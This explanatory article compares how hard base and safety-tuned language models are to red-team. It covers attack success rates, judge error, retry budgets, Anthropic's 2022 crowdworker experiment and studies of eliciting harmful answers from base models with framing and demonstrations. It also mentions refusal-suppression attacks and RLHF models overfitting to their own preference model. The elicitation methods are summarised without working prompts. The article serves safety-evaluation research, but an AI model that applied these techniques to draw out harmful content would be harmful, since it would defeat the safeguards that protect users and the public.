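# Red-teaming base and tuned language models: why the difficulty differs and what that means for safety evaluations

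## Base models, tuned models and what "hard to red-team" means

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time, computing each piece from the text before it. Developers first train a base model, which learns only to continue text. Further training turns it into a tuned model, the kind used in chat assistants, which follows instructions and usually declines harmful ones. Red-teaming means trying to make a model produce harmful output in order to find and measure its failures.

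Whether a base model or its tuned version is harder to red-team depends on how the attacker prompts, how skilled the attacker is and how the tester scores the output. The tuned model is often harder because its developers trained it to refuse. But a base model may also give an attacker no usable information, because it may follow a dangerous question with five more questions, as if the text were an exam paper, instead of answering it. Developers and regulators use red-team results as evidence about whether a model is safe to release, so they need to know what a given result depended on.

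### From base model to assistant

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer splits a very large body of text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and trains the model to predict each token from the ones before it. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂, …, training adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, to raise the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). In other words, the model learns to give a high probability to the token that came next. This objective has no term for questions, answers or harm. The model learns which words tend to follow which in manuals, forum arguments and fiction, and it also acquires a good deal of knowledge, because knowledge helps prediction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and calls the resulting model a "base model".

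Post-training comes next. In supervised instruction tuning, the developer continues training the model on requests paired with good responses, so that it predicts the text of a helpful reply. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons instead. People look at two responses and pick one, a second model learns to score responses as those people would, and the developer trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a version aimed at safety, in which crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn of a conversation. A preference model trained on those choices scored replies for harmlessness, and the language model was trained to maximise that score.

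A model can learn to follow instructions without learning to refuse harmful ones, or the reverse. In *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), researchers tuned a base model only on benign instructions, and it tended to comply with unsafe requests too. Such a model is called helpful-only, meaning that it follows instructions but either never learned to refuse or had its refusals trained away by its developers. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) points out that developers may train helpfulness and refusal together, in which case training produces no helpful-only version and someone has to make one separately.

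A prompted base model is another version that needs no further training. It is a base model with some framing placed before the request, typically a few lines of example dialogue, so that the most likely continuation is an assistant's reply. Even the "plain" language model that Ganguli and colleagues tested had one example conversation in front of it. Their "prompted" model had 14, written to show a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They also trained variants that kept the effect of the 14 examples without needing the text, and they began RLHF from a prompted model. None of their models was a base model given a question with no preceding text, which matters when interpreting their 2022 human experiment.

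The word "base" is confusing elsewhere too. The *International AI Safety Report* defines a base model as the product of pretraining, but later describes model release as making "the base model" accessible, whether as a download or through a paid interface, even though developers have often tuned the models they release this way extensively. In other papers, "base" means whatever model the experiment started from, tuned or not. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), the "base" prompt is the harmful request before an attacker alters it.

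In the strict sense, a base model has been trained only to predict the next piece of text, but some models also receive safety training during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) built safety measures into that stage and tested how often the resulting models completed unsafe prompts. Its models did so 11% of the time, compared with 44% for a standard base model. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varies when in pretraining such measures begin. Readers therefore need to know how a "base model" was trained to interpret a claim that it was easy or hard to attack.

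### Capability, propensity and elicitation

The term red-teaming comes from defence exercises in which one team plays the adversary, and *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that work on AI still largely inherits that adversarial framing. Ganguli and colleagues defined it as probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating the model to avoid them. Later usage tends to cover only the probing. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish two kinds of test. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model needs safeguards, meaning refusal training together with filters and monitors outside the model. Red-teaming tests whether the safeguards are good enough and measures how difficult it is to get at the dangerous capability.

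That division rests on a distinction between capability, which is what a model can produce when someone elicits it well, and propensity, which is how often it produces harmful output under given conditions. Regulators have begun to use this distinction. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI, as the Georgetown research centre CSET summarises it, providers are expected to examine both. Refusal training acts mainly on propensity, and a low propensity can hide a capability that is still there. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports an example. After the researchers removed some of a model's weights, it sometimes refused almost everything to do with harm, including requests merely to recognise or explain it. They could not tell whether the underlying abilities were gone or blocked by what they call a "refusal gate", so they had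 to get past the refusals before they could measure anything else.

Elicitation is the general term for using prompting, sampling, tools or extra training to bring out what a model can do. It is never complete, because someone may always find a better prompt. For that reason, Bowen and colleagues recommend treating evaluation results as lower bounds.

### Whose difficulty?

Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a stated judge (a person, a classifier or another language model) counts as having produced harmful output. Chouldechova and colleagues use measurement theory from the social sciences to show that this rate depends on the test as well as the model. It estimates a probability that has a definite value only once the tester has fixed what counts as success, which harmful requests are included, and the attacker's constraints, resources and information.

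The attack method can affect the success rate more than any other factor, so the same model can be hard to red-team with one method and easy with another. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran two attacks on two of Meta's tuned models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the same 520 requests each time. One attack searches automatically for a string of characters to add to the request. A human annotator judged it successful on 4.2% of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama-3. The other attack suppresses refusal inside the network, and its success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher, depending on the model and the judge. It also requires access to the weights, which users of a hosted chatbot do not have.

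Budget matters nearly as much. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to a published comparison in which a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new attack had 392 tries per request and the older one a single try. At 392 tries, a request with a 1% chance per try succeeds about 98% of the time. In their own experiment they used no attack at all: they put 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, unaltered, 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and got at least one success on 83% of them. (Some of the requests were hardly harmful, as they also show, which inflates the figure.)

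Two models with the same single-attempt attack success rate can differ widely when the attacker retries. If a model always complies with 4 requests in 100 and never with the rest, the success rate stays at 4% however many times the attacker repeats each request. If the model instead has a 4% chance of complying with any request on each try, an attacker who tries each request 50 times can expect to succeed on 87% of them.

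Shah and colleagues deliberately give their red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser settings on them, because a real adversary may put in far more effort than a test allows. Tests by such a team and tests by casual users therefore measure different things, even on the same model.

How vulnerable a model appears also depends on the judge used to score the attacks. Wan and colleagues had eight automated judges score identical outputs from the character-string attack. Llama-2 appeared more vulnerable under a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark (4.4% against 1.9%), while Llama-3 appeared more vulnerable under OpenAI's moderation tool (7.7% against 3.5%). The classifier missed many successful attacks on Llama-3 that requested misinformation, and the moderation tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Only the moderation tool's gap remains statistically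 significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the human reference labels come from one annotator, so these results are better evidence about the judges than about the two Llama models.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the general form of the problem. If α is the true success rate, the rate a tester should expect to observe is

observed rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Both can differ from one model's outputs to another's. In their example two systems have the same true rate, 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the observed rates come out at 60% and 46%. A base model's rambling continuation and a tuned model's polished reply are less alike than the outputs of two chat models, so unequal errors are a live worry in any comparison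 between them.

### Three steps to a successful attempt

"Difficulty" becomes more tractable once one asks where an attempt fails. For a single attempt,

P(success) = P(the model engages with the request) × P(it does not refuse, given that it engages) × P(the answer is accurate and detailed enough to matter, given that it complies).

A model engages with a text when it treats it as a request, whether it then helps or declines. Multiplying the three probabilities is exact, even if the steps aren't independent, as long as each probability is calculated only from the attempts that passed the previous step.

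Evaluators increasingly measure these steps separately. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports tests of Olmo-3-7B-Base, an openly available base model, in a simple user-and-assistant frame. It labels refusal and harm separately because a response can avoid refusing without complying. Even the harm label includes replies that only begin to comply or merely repeat the request. The refusal step is unclear in tuned models for a different reason. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training a model to offer cautions, safe alternatives and whatever information it can safely give instead of a flat refusal. Such a reply gets past the refusal step but doesn't provide the harmful content requested.

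Content is where testers look least. Red-team exercises typically end as soon as harmful text appears, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), and leave open whether anybody could use it. Bowen and colleagues did look, with models from 2024. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of 39 openly dangerous requests and o1 with 10–15%. Two models with much the same knowledge differed at least threefold in their readiness to share it. (One cannot simply multiply these figures together, since the accuracy comes from different questions and not from the answers the models gave when they complied.)

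A worked example shows what the decomposition can do. All the numbers in it are invented.

| Version and approach | Engages | Does not refuse | Answer good enough | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, asked directly | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.7% |
| Tuned model, asked directly | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 3.9% |
| Base model, skilled elicitation | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 54% |
| Tuned model, skilled elicitation | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 24% |

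When asked directly, the base model is slightly harder to red-team than the tuned model. It seldom refuses, but it usually drifts away from the request, and when it does answer, the answer is poor. The tuned model nearly always understands what the attacker wants and nearly always declines. Skilled elicitation reverses the ranking without changing either model. It removes most of the base model's obstacles, because framing and selection can get the model to engage and supply much of the quality. The success rate rises twentyfold for the base model and sixfold for the tuned model. The tuned model still refuses more than half of the attempts, and the quality of the answers that get through falls from 0.80 to 0.60. The attack itself is a plausible cause of this drop, since Chouldechova and colleagues note that attacks built on nonsense strings may make a model more prone to invented answers.

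The choice of judge can also reverse which model looks harder to red-team. On the direct questions, a judge that only searches for refusal phrases would count every other output as a success, including the base model's off-topic text. The success rate would then be 97% for the base model (1 − 0.30 × 0.10) and 7% for the tuned one (1 − 0.98 × 0.95). With a judge that checks for compliance but not quality, the rates would be 27% and 5%. The base model has the lower rate, 2.7% against 3.9%, only if the judge requires a usable answer. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 14 used a refusal-phrase judge, some of them alongside other judges.

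## The 2022 experiment that compared them directly

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic paid 324 people to attack language models through a chat window. Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks, some on models with no safety training and some on models tuned to be harmless. The experiment is probably still the closest anyone has come to having people attack a base model and its tuned version under the same conditions. Its best-known finding is that larger RLHF models were harder to attack than smaller ones, while the other types showed no such trend. However, that finding appears on only one of the experiment's two measures, and even the untuned models were given some help acting as assistants.

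### How the attacks worked

The set-up resembled that of *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), in which crowdworkers held 5,784 conversations where they tried to goad a bot into unsafe replies. Those bots had at most 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Anthropic's models had 2.7, 13 and 52 billion (2.7B, 13B and 52B).

Anthropic recruited 307 workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. Anthropic instructed them to make the assistant behave badly and gave a few example topics, but otherwise left the method to them. Workers wrote a short description of their planned attack before starting the conversation, which usually ran for up to four turns.

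Workers chose between two replies at each turn, which produced the comparisons Anthropic needed for training but also gave the workers twice as many chances to get a harmful reply. If each reply had an independent 10% chance of being harmful, a four-turn conversation with one reply per turn would have a 34% chance of containing at least one harmful reply (1 − 0.9⁴). With two replies per turn, the chance would be 57% (1 − 0.9⁸). The workers therefore probably succeeded more often than they would have with an ordinary chatbot.

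The researchers assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they faced. They tested four types of model, each in all three sizes: the plain model with one example conversation, the prompted model with 14, the RLHF model, and a rejection-sampling model. The rejection-sampling model was the prompted model with a filter. It generated 16 replies, the preference model used for RLHF ranked them, and the worker saw only the two ranked least harmful.

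Rejection sampling changes nothing inside the language model, but it can still be a strong defence. Suppose that 80% of the prompted model's replies to some attack are harmful, and that the preference model ranks them perfectly. A worker who sees two unfiltered replies gets at least one harmful reply 96% of the time. With the filter in place, this happens only if at least 15 of the 16 replies are harmful, which has a probability of 14%. (The 80% is invented, and a real preference model makes mistakes, so the real gain is smaller.)

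Most combinations of model type and size received between 1,151 and 3,081 attacks. The exception was the 52B prompted model, which received 17,739, nearly half of the total, because the researchers used those attacks to train the preference model. The plain models of all three sizes received 5,152 attacks combined.

### Two measures, two sets of results

After each conversation, workers rated their own success from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, with more at 0. Overall, workers reported success in about 35% of attacks.

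The other measure came from the preference model. It gave each of the assistant's replies a harmlessness score based on the reply and everything before it, and the researchers kept the lowest score in the conversation:

minimum harmlessness = min over turns t of r(replyₜ | everything before replyₜ).

A low value means that at least one reply looked very harmful. Using the average over turns instead of the minimum made little difference to the results.

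*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained these models and how to interpret their scores. If two replies differ by Δ points, people should prefer the higher-scoring one with a probability of about 1 / (1 + e^−Δ), which is 73% for a one-point gap and 88% for a two-point gap. When the researchers checked this against real choices, it held well for preference models trained only on helpfulness and slightly less well for those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

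Ganguli and colleagues report the following patterns.

| Comparison | Workers' own ratings | Minimum harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain against prompted | No discernible difference | Little difference, but at 52B the plain model scored as less harmful |
| Rejection sampling | Hardest to attack | Hardest to attack, level with RLHF at 52B |
| RLHF as size grows | No clear trend | Clearly harder to attack |
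| Other types as size grows | No clear trend | Flat |

The paper shows the averages in charts but doesn't list their exact values. Readers can calculate these from the public dataset, which includes the rating and score for each attack.

The researchers were most surprised that the 14 example conversations made no clear difference. In earlier tests, the same prompt had made models noticeably less toxic, especially at 52B. Those tests used a fixed set of text openings, which the researchers suggest are less adversarial than a person actively trying to get a bad reply. A few polite examples may set the tone of a conversation but not stop a user from changing it.

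Rejection sampling did best, but Ganguli and colleagues add that its replies tended to be harmless because they were evasive. The result also makes it harder to rank base and tuned models simply, because the hardest system to attack at the two smaller sizes had no safety training in its language model. A filter protected it, and anyone who could run the language model without the filter would be attacking the prompted model, which was among the easiest to attack.

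The RLHF models were harder to attack than the plain ones on the harmlessness score, at least for the larger models. On the workers' own ratings, Ganguli and colleagues single out only rejection sampling as particularly difficult to attack and make no such claim for RLHF. The paper's abstract says that RLHF models get harder to attack as they get larger, but doesn't mention that this trend comes from the harmlessness score alone.

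Safety training also left many failures in place. RLHF and rejection sampling both reduced average harm, but each still produced some very low-scoring conversations. In the examples the researchers print, the model goes along with the attacker at first and becomes reluctant only as the requests get worse.

### A plain model is not a raw base model

Even the plain model had an example conversation in its prompt, so it probably engaged with most requests. A worker who asked it for something harmful could expect an assistant-style reply.

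The similar results for plain and prompted models therefore show that, once a model is acting as an assistant, 13 more examples of good behaviour give little protection from a hostile user. They do not show how an amateur would fare against a model that has not been prompted to act as one.

An untuned model looks safer only in the 52B comparison, where the plain model scored as less harmful than the prompted one. Ganguli and colleagues call this counter-intuitive and offer no explanation. One possibility is that the 14 examples taught the model to be helpful as well as harmless, and that a large model learned the helpfulness well enough to help attackers. Another is that the preference model used as the judge was better at recognising harm in the 52B prompted model's replies than in the plain model's, because it was trained on attacks on the prompted model. The workers' ratings show no matching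 difference, so the result is weak evidence that base models are harder to red-team.

### The judge that the model trained against

The strongest evidence that RLHF models are harder to attack comes from a score that the researchers had trained them to maximise. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that they expected the RLHF models to do well on it by design. This weakens the evidence because a model can raise its score either by becoming less harmful or by learning what this particular scoring model rates highly.

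Bai and colleagues tested for the second possibility. They split their preference data in half, trained a preference model on each half, then tuned language models against one preference model and compared its scores with the other's. The scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which those from the preference model used in training were higher. So at least part of a high score can come from overfitting to that preference model. Ganguli and colleagues do not report scores from a preference model that was not used to train their RLHF models.

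This could affect the size trend too. The researchers trained each RLHF model against a preference model of its own size, but they say only that they scored the conversations with "our harmlessness preference model." If they used the 52B version throughout, then only the 52B RLHF model was scored by the same preference model it was trained against, and its score would be the most inflated. But Bai and colleagues found that larger preference models are more robust to this kind of overfitting, which would make the 52B result more trustworthy than the results for smaller models.

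Two other results suggest that the safety training did work. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with two models at once and choose between their replies, so that people did the judging. Models tuned to be both helpful and harmless came out much less harmful than models tuned only to be helpful, which were "far easier to red-team". *Constitutional AI* (2022), another Anthropic paper, describes a separate judge that learned to predict the 0–4 ratings. On 64 hand-picked red-team prompts, with 256 responses to each, models trained for helpfulness alone became more harmful during training, and models trained for both became less so. The paper cautions that workers may use the 0–4 scale differently. (It also describes the experiment as showing one reply per turn, where Ganguli and colleagues describe two.)

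These results make it likely that harmlessness training made Anthropic's models harder to attack. Tuning in general did not have this effect, since helpful-only RLHF made them easier to attack. It is less certain that the advantage grows with model size, because the workers' own ratings do not show it.

### What counted as a success

To measure agreement on whether an attack succeeded, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 attacks, half on the 52B prompted model and half on the 52B RLHF model. They used Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.32 among the reviewers and the original attacker, and rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success (3 or 4) and failure (0 to 2). Leaving out the attacker's rating raised it further, to 0.55, so attackers seem to have judged their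 own work somewhat differently from outsiders.

If raters called 35% of attacks successful, a kappa of 0.49 would mean that two raters agreed about 77% of the time, compared with 54.5% (0.35² + 0.65²) if they answered at random at that rate. They would disagree about whether the attack had worked in nearly a quarter of the conversations they both read.

This noise matters most for the results that show no difference. The formula for the observed success rate in the previous section implies that, if a judge makes the same errors on two models,

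observed difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference.

If a judge recognizes 80% of successful attacks but also counts 20% of failed ones as successes, the measured difference between two models' success rates will be 60% of the true difference. Errors like these in the workers' ratings could have hidden a modest gap between plain and prompted models, or a modest trend with model size. If the error rates differ between models, the ratings could also show a gap that doesn't exist. The review included no conversations with the plain models, so it doesn't show whether people judge their output as consistently as an assistant's.

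The preference model has the same weakness, because it learned from the same kind of worker. When Bai and colleagues compared their own choices with crowdworkers' on about 320 pairs of replies, the two groups agreed about 63% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. The harmlessness score also partly reflects helpfulness, because the researchers trained the preference model on judgments of helpfulness as well, so a reply could lose points for being useless.

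Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether their workers had any specialist knowledge, and they admit that some attacks needed it. A person without training in chemistry can't tell whether instructions for making a drug would work. The researchers did ask workers how actionable the replies were, but saw no clear signal in the answers and left them out. Some of the addresses the models gave when workers asked for personal information were invented. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues more generally that annotators without expertise may have no real opinion on technical harm, and reports that harm ratings of equivalent prompts sometimes swung by 100 points with the wording. The 2022 experiment is therefore mainly evidence about whether a model will say something that looks bad to a layperson, and provides little evidence about whether it will give information that a capable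 criminal could use.

The kinds of attack that workers tried also support this conclusion. Discrimination, hate speech and violence were the most common topics in the sample that reviewers labelled. The models were trained partly on Python code, but the researchers observed no attacks that asked for harmful programs. This may be partly because the researchers asked for "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and did not mention code in the instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) supports this explanation with simulations in which language models played the attackers. Changing the instructions changed both the attacks and the harms they uncovered.

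### A few workers made most of the attacks

About 80% of the attacks came from roughly 50 people, or 15% of the workers. Some attacks followed a template, in which a worker repeatedly asked for an insult and changed only the target and the first letter. Workers on Mechanical Turk were paid per set of five conversations, so they earned more by working quickly than by devising inventive attacks.

The workers also differed in skill. Ganguli and colleagues estimated how effective each one was at producing low harmlessness scores, and some were clearly better than average while others were clearly worse. If the better attackers had happened to face one type of model more often, that type would have looked easier to attack. To rule this out, the researchers fitted a statistical model of roughly this form:

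outcome = worker's average effect + model type + model size + (type × size) + harmfulness of the planned attack + recruitment platform.

The main results held. This is good evidence that a lucky allocation of skilled workers did not produce them.

But the analysis estimates a single effect for each worker, which shifts that person's results by the same amount on every model, so it can't show whether skill matters more against some models than others. A worker who was excellent with plain models and mediocre with RLHF models would appear slightly better than average at both. The relative difficulty of base and tuned models may depend on this interaction, because a skilled attacker may know how to frame a request for a base model when a beginner does not. The public dataset identifies each worker by number, so another researcher could add a term for the interaction. Even then, the data would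 only cover skill up to the level of the best crowdworkers. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found successful types of attack that don't appear in the crowdworkers' data.

The analysis also doesn't control for the attackers' practice. Rejection sampling and RLHF both needed a preference model trained on earlier attacks, so workers can't have faced all four model types from the beginning. Bai and colleagues believe the quality of their crowdworkers probably improved as the project went on. If so, the later models faced more practised attackers, and the experiment may understate how much the safety training helped.

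### Later human comparisons

DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (September 2022) reported a similar test. DeepMind had tuned a dialogue agent, Sparrow, with human feedback and a set of rules, such as a ban on threatening statements. Participants who tried to trick Sparrow into breaking the rules succeeded 8% of the time. DeepMind's original dialogue model broke them roughly three times as often under the same kind of probing. The difference is in the same direction as in Anthropic's results for harmlessness training, and the judgments were based on specific rules, which are easier to apply than a general idea of harm. But both models were already dialogue agents, so this comparison also leaves out the base model.

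Since then, large human red-teaming exercises have concentrated on finished products. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) covers three of the largest public exercises run by outside organisations, all on production models that had already received safety training. In one of them, a late-2024 pilot with the US standards institute NIST, any adult living in the United States could enter the qualifying round, and participants attacked three models. Company red teams have had a different purpose. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a cycle at Microsoft in which a red team probed for failures and its findings guided the next round of safety training. This helps improve a particular model but gives the company little reason to attack the base version as well.

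A search of research papers up to October 2026 found no study that gave experts blind access to the base and tuned versions of one model. The search did not cover system cards (the safety documents that developers publish with new models), one of which may describe such a test.

The closest recent evidence comes from fixed prompts rather than human red-teamers. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares twelve checkpoints of OLMo 3, a 7B model whose developers released versions from several stages of training. On the SORRY-Bench benchmark, the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of prompts, compared with 3.9% for the final Instruct version, an ordinary assistant, and 7.6% for the final Think version, which reasons before answering. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the rates were 35.4% for the base model, 9.8% for Instruct and 15.3% for Think.

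More training did not always reduce unsafe answers. The Instruct version had lower rates of unsafe answers after supervised tuning alone (3.0% and 4.8%) than at the end of its training. One version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model was less safe than the base model on both benchmarks. As with Anthropic's helpful-only models, the effect depended on what the training rewarded.

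The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the SORRY-Bench prompts and none to the other 61%. It may have declined some of those requests and gone off topic on others, but the unsafe rate alone can't distinguish the two. A fixed list of prompts also can't show how often a person could have got an unsafe answer by framing the request differently.

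## Getting a usable answer from a base model

A base model often gives an attacker nothing useful because it may continue a question with something other than an answer. A well-framed prompt removes much of this obstacle. Tuning removes it too, with no effort from the attacker, so a tuned model with weak refusals can be easier to misuse than the base model it was built from.

### What a base model does with a bare request

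Some of the clearest published examples come from GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter base model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) shows its output beside that of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions. One prompt defined "serendipity" and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote three more definitions, each followed by the same instruction. When a prompt asked for a shopping list based on a recipe, GPT-3 added the recipe's next step, baking the dish. A request in French for a story about a time-travelling frog produced three more story assignments.

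A base model predicts how a document might go on, and a question can reasonably be followed by something other than an answer. Suppose someone types "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?" and nothing else. The program running the model picks the next token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities the model gives. A line break is likely. After that, words that begin an answer might have a high probability, but so might "How" or "What", because many web pages list household questions one after another. "I" is also plausible, since people on forums often state a problem and then describe it. If the program picks "How", the text looks more like a list of questions, and a third question becomes more likely after the second. Predicting the next token doesn't require working out what the user wanted, so the text won't reliably return to an answer.

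Dangerous requests can also go unanswered. When asked about petty theft, GPT-3 listed four other questions, two of them about romantic relationships. Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the contrast with InstructGPT, so the examples don't show how often GPT-3 fails to answer. They do report that it answered one question, about a piece of computer code, about half the time. In the printed example, it wrote four multiple-choice options instead. GPT-3 also did well when the prompt looked like text that is normally followed by answers. Given a news article ending in three numbered questions, it wrote three short numbered answers.

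*Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists similar failures in later base models. The models repeat the question, add new ones or supply background information. When they do answer, the reply may be simplistic or amount to "I don't know".

Newer base models may have picked up some assistant behaviour because their pretraining text can include chatbot output. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats an older OpenAI model as relatively "clean" for this reason, and cautions that base models like Llama and Mistral may have been trained on such text.

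In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) tested four base models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families on 805 everyday instructions. Human raters found only 1–6% of the replies acceptable. More familiar formatting would probably have helped, since the researchers appear to have used a chat layout with special markers that the models had little chance to learn in pretraining. With ordinary "Query" and "Answer" labels, two of the same models produced text that was at least relevant to the instructions.

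### How framing changes the likely continuation

A user can change what a base model writes by changing what kind of document the text appears to be. One way to describe this is to treat the model's prediction as an average over kinds of document:

P(continuation | text) = Σ P(kind | text) × P(continuation | text, kind).

Take the candle-wax question again, with invented numbers. Suppose that, on its own, it has a 40% chance of coming from a list of questions, a 35% chance of coming from a forum post in which the writer goes on to describe the problem, and a 25% chance of coming from a page of questions with answers. Now put two other household questions in front of it, each with a full answer. Text like that would rarely appear in a list of questions (say 1 time in 100) or a forum post (2 in 100), but it would be common on a page of answers (50 in 100). Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

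P(page of answers | examples) = (0.25 × 0.50) / (0.40 × 0.01 + 0.35 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.50) ≈ 0.92.

Two harmless examples have raised the chance of an answer from one in four to more than nine in ten, without changing the model's weights. This is a simplification, because a language model doesn't contain a tidy list of document types. But researchers have used similar reasoning to explain in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Wang and colleagues drew on that research for their attack.

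Examples in the prompt also affect the quality of the answer. If both sample answers explain what to do and why, a three-word reply to a question about candle wax would not fit the pattern. A label such as "Answer:" on its own makes a reply likely but has little effect on how long or careful it is.

GPT-3 could do many tasks, but users needed "carefully engineered text prompts" to get it to do them, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). Ouyang and colleagues measured how much such a prompt could help. Two of them spent an hour each looking for text to put before users' instructions, and the team kept the version that scored best with the reward model, which predicts people's preferences. People preferred the output of InstructGPT, the tuned version of GPT-3, 85% of the time when GPT-3 ran without this text and 71% of the time when it ran with it.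 The text roughly doubled GPT-3's share of wins, from 15% to 29%, but GPT-3 remained well behind InstructGPT.

### What pretraining already provides

If a few examples can turn a base model into a passable assistant, much of the ability to follow instructions must come from pretraining. An and colleagues tested this with a method they call response tuning. Ordinary instruction tuning raises log p(response | instruction), the log probability of a good response given an instruction. Response tuning leaves out the instruction and raises only log p(response). The model is therefore trained on examples of an assistant's replies without being shown which request each one answers.

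Human raters found 81–97% of replies acceptable after response tuning, depending on the model and training data, compared with 86–99% after ordinary instruction tuning. The smallest of the three datasets contained only 1,000 responses. In another test, Llama-3.1-8B still responded appropriately to a wide range of instructions after being tuned on 1,000 news passages that another model had edited for readability and tone.

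An and colleagues repeated the central test on OLMo-7B to check whether response tuning had only brought out a chat format that these base models had already learned from transcripts in pretraining. OLMo-7B's training data is public and reportedly contains no text in that format, and the result still held.

Response tuning changes the model's weights, but the researchers got a similar result from prompting alone. They showed Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B a few example replies without the matching instructions, followed by a new instruction. GPT-4 rated the models' answers about as highly as when the prompt included the instruction for each example reply.

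Training on instructions paired with responses helps a model follow instructions somewhat more precisely. On detailed instructions that break down into separate requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of the requirements after instruction tuning and 69% after response tuning.

Tuning didn't add knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge, the untuned Llama-3.1-8B answered 63.4% of questions correctly, compared with 59.8% after instruction tuning on one of the datasets. Yet the untuned model gave acceptable replies to only 5% of everyday instructions, while the tuned one did so for 99%. A tester who sees mostly useless output from a base model has therefore learned very little about what knowledge the model contains.

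### Harmful questions and worked examples

Wang and colleagues examined whether harmful questions work the same way. They used 240 questions, 30 in each of eight categories that OpenAI prohibited, such as malware and fraud. They put these to five base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: three sizes of LLaMA2, plus Baichuan2 and InternLM. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 on relevance (how well it obeyed the request), clarity, factuality, depth and technical detail.

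The researchers prompted the base models both directly and with demonstrations (example questions and answers written for the purpose). For comparison, they fine-tuned the chat version of each model for misuse. The table gives some results for the smallest LLaMA2 model.

| Model and approach | Relevance | Detail | Average of all five scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, asked directly | 3.93 | 2.18 | 3.05 |
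| LLaMA2-7B, prompt for a safe assistant | 2.52 | 1.98 | 3.61 |
| LLaMA2-7B, simpler examples | 4.57 | 2.55 | 3.75 |
| Chat version, fine-tuned for misuse | 3.92 | 2.85 | 3.93 |
| LLaMA2-7B, researchers' demonstrations | 4.44 | 3.52 | 4.30 |

Even when asked directly, the base model usually stayed on the subject. The demonstrations raised its relevance score by only about half a point but its detail score by 1.34, so they seem to have improved the quality of the answer more than the chance of getting one. The simpler examples fit this reading, since they produced the highest relevance score but thin answers. However, even the direct prompts used the labels "Query:" and "Answer:" to mark the question and the space for a reply. Without those labels, the model would probably have produced more wandering text.

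The average score, which Wang and colleagues treat as a measure of risk, is misleading. The second row of the table gives the results for a prompt that other researchers designed to make base models act like safe, helpful assistants. Relevance fell sharply, meaning the model complied less with the harmful requests, but the average rose from 3.05 to 3.61. This can happen because a polite reply that gives the attacker nothing can still be clear and factually correct. The effect was stronger on the 70-billion-parameter model, where relevance fell from 3.55 to 1.22 and the average still rose slightly, from 3.13 to 3.29.

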